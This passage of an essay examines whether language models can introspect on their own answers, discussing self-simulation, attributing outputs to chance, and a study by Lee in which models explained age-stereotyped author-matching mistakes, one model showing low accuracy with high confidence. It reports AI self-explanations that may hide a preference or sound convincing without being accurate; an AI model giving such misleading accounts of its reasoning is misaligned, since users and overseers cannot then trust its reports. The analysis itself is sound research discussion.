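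A model might arrive at the right odds by working out again what it would say. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises this possibility about an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which models learned to predict their own answers better than other models could. It argues that such self-simulation doesn't require a model to represent its own states. Self-simulation would still be good enough for a user who wants to know whether a case was close.

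### Why this run came out as it did

Even if a model knew its exact odds, it could add only that sampling had produced the less likely answer. If it had reasoned first, it would also need to find where its reasoning turned toward that answer, which the text of a single run doesn't show. Attributing the answer simply to chance could hide a preference, as it did when models picked weekend activities.

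Lee's study shows how convincing a model's account of a single run can be. After 603 of the matching sessions, Lee revealed the true authors and asked the models what had led to their original choices. Most of the models had often attributed the 17-year-old's formal, cautious answer to an adult. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using a form of the word "stereotyping" in its explanations in 68 of 114 sessions, compared with 18 of 96 for Claude Fable 5. Yet in the version without background information, DeepSeek had the lowest accuracy of the six models, 23%, and the highest average confidence, 88%.

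Lee concludes that a fluent diagnosis is no sign of good judgment. That seems right, but the diagnosis could still be true. DeepSeek had far more mistakes to explain, and if a model relies heavily on stereotypes, an explanation that says so is correct. Lee also counted words without checking what each explanation claimed, and the study used only three texts.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results are more useful for the question of chance. Without background information, it matched the teenager's text correctly in 20 of 40 sessions. The order of the texts and labels varied, which may account for some of the difference between sessions. But the model presumably associated formal writing with age in all 40 sessions, so that association could explain why the mistake was likely, but not why the model made it in some sessions and not others.
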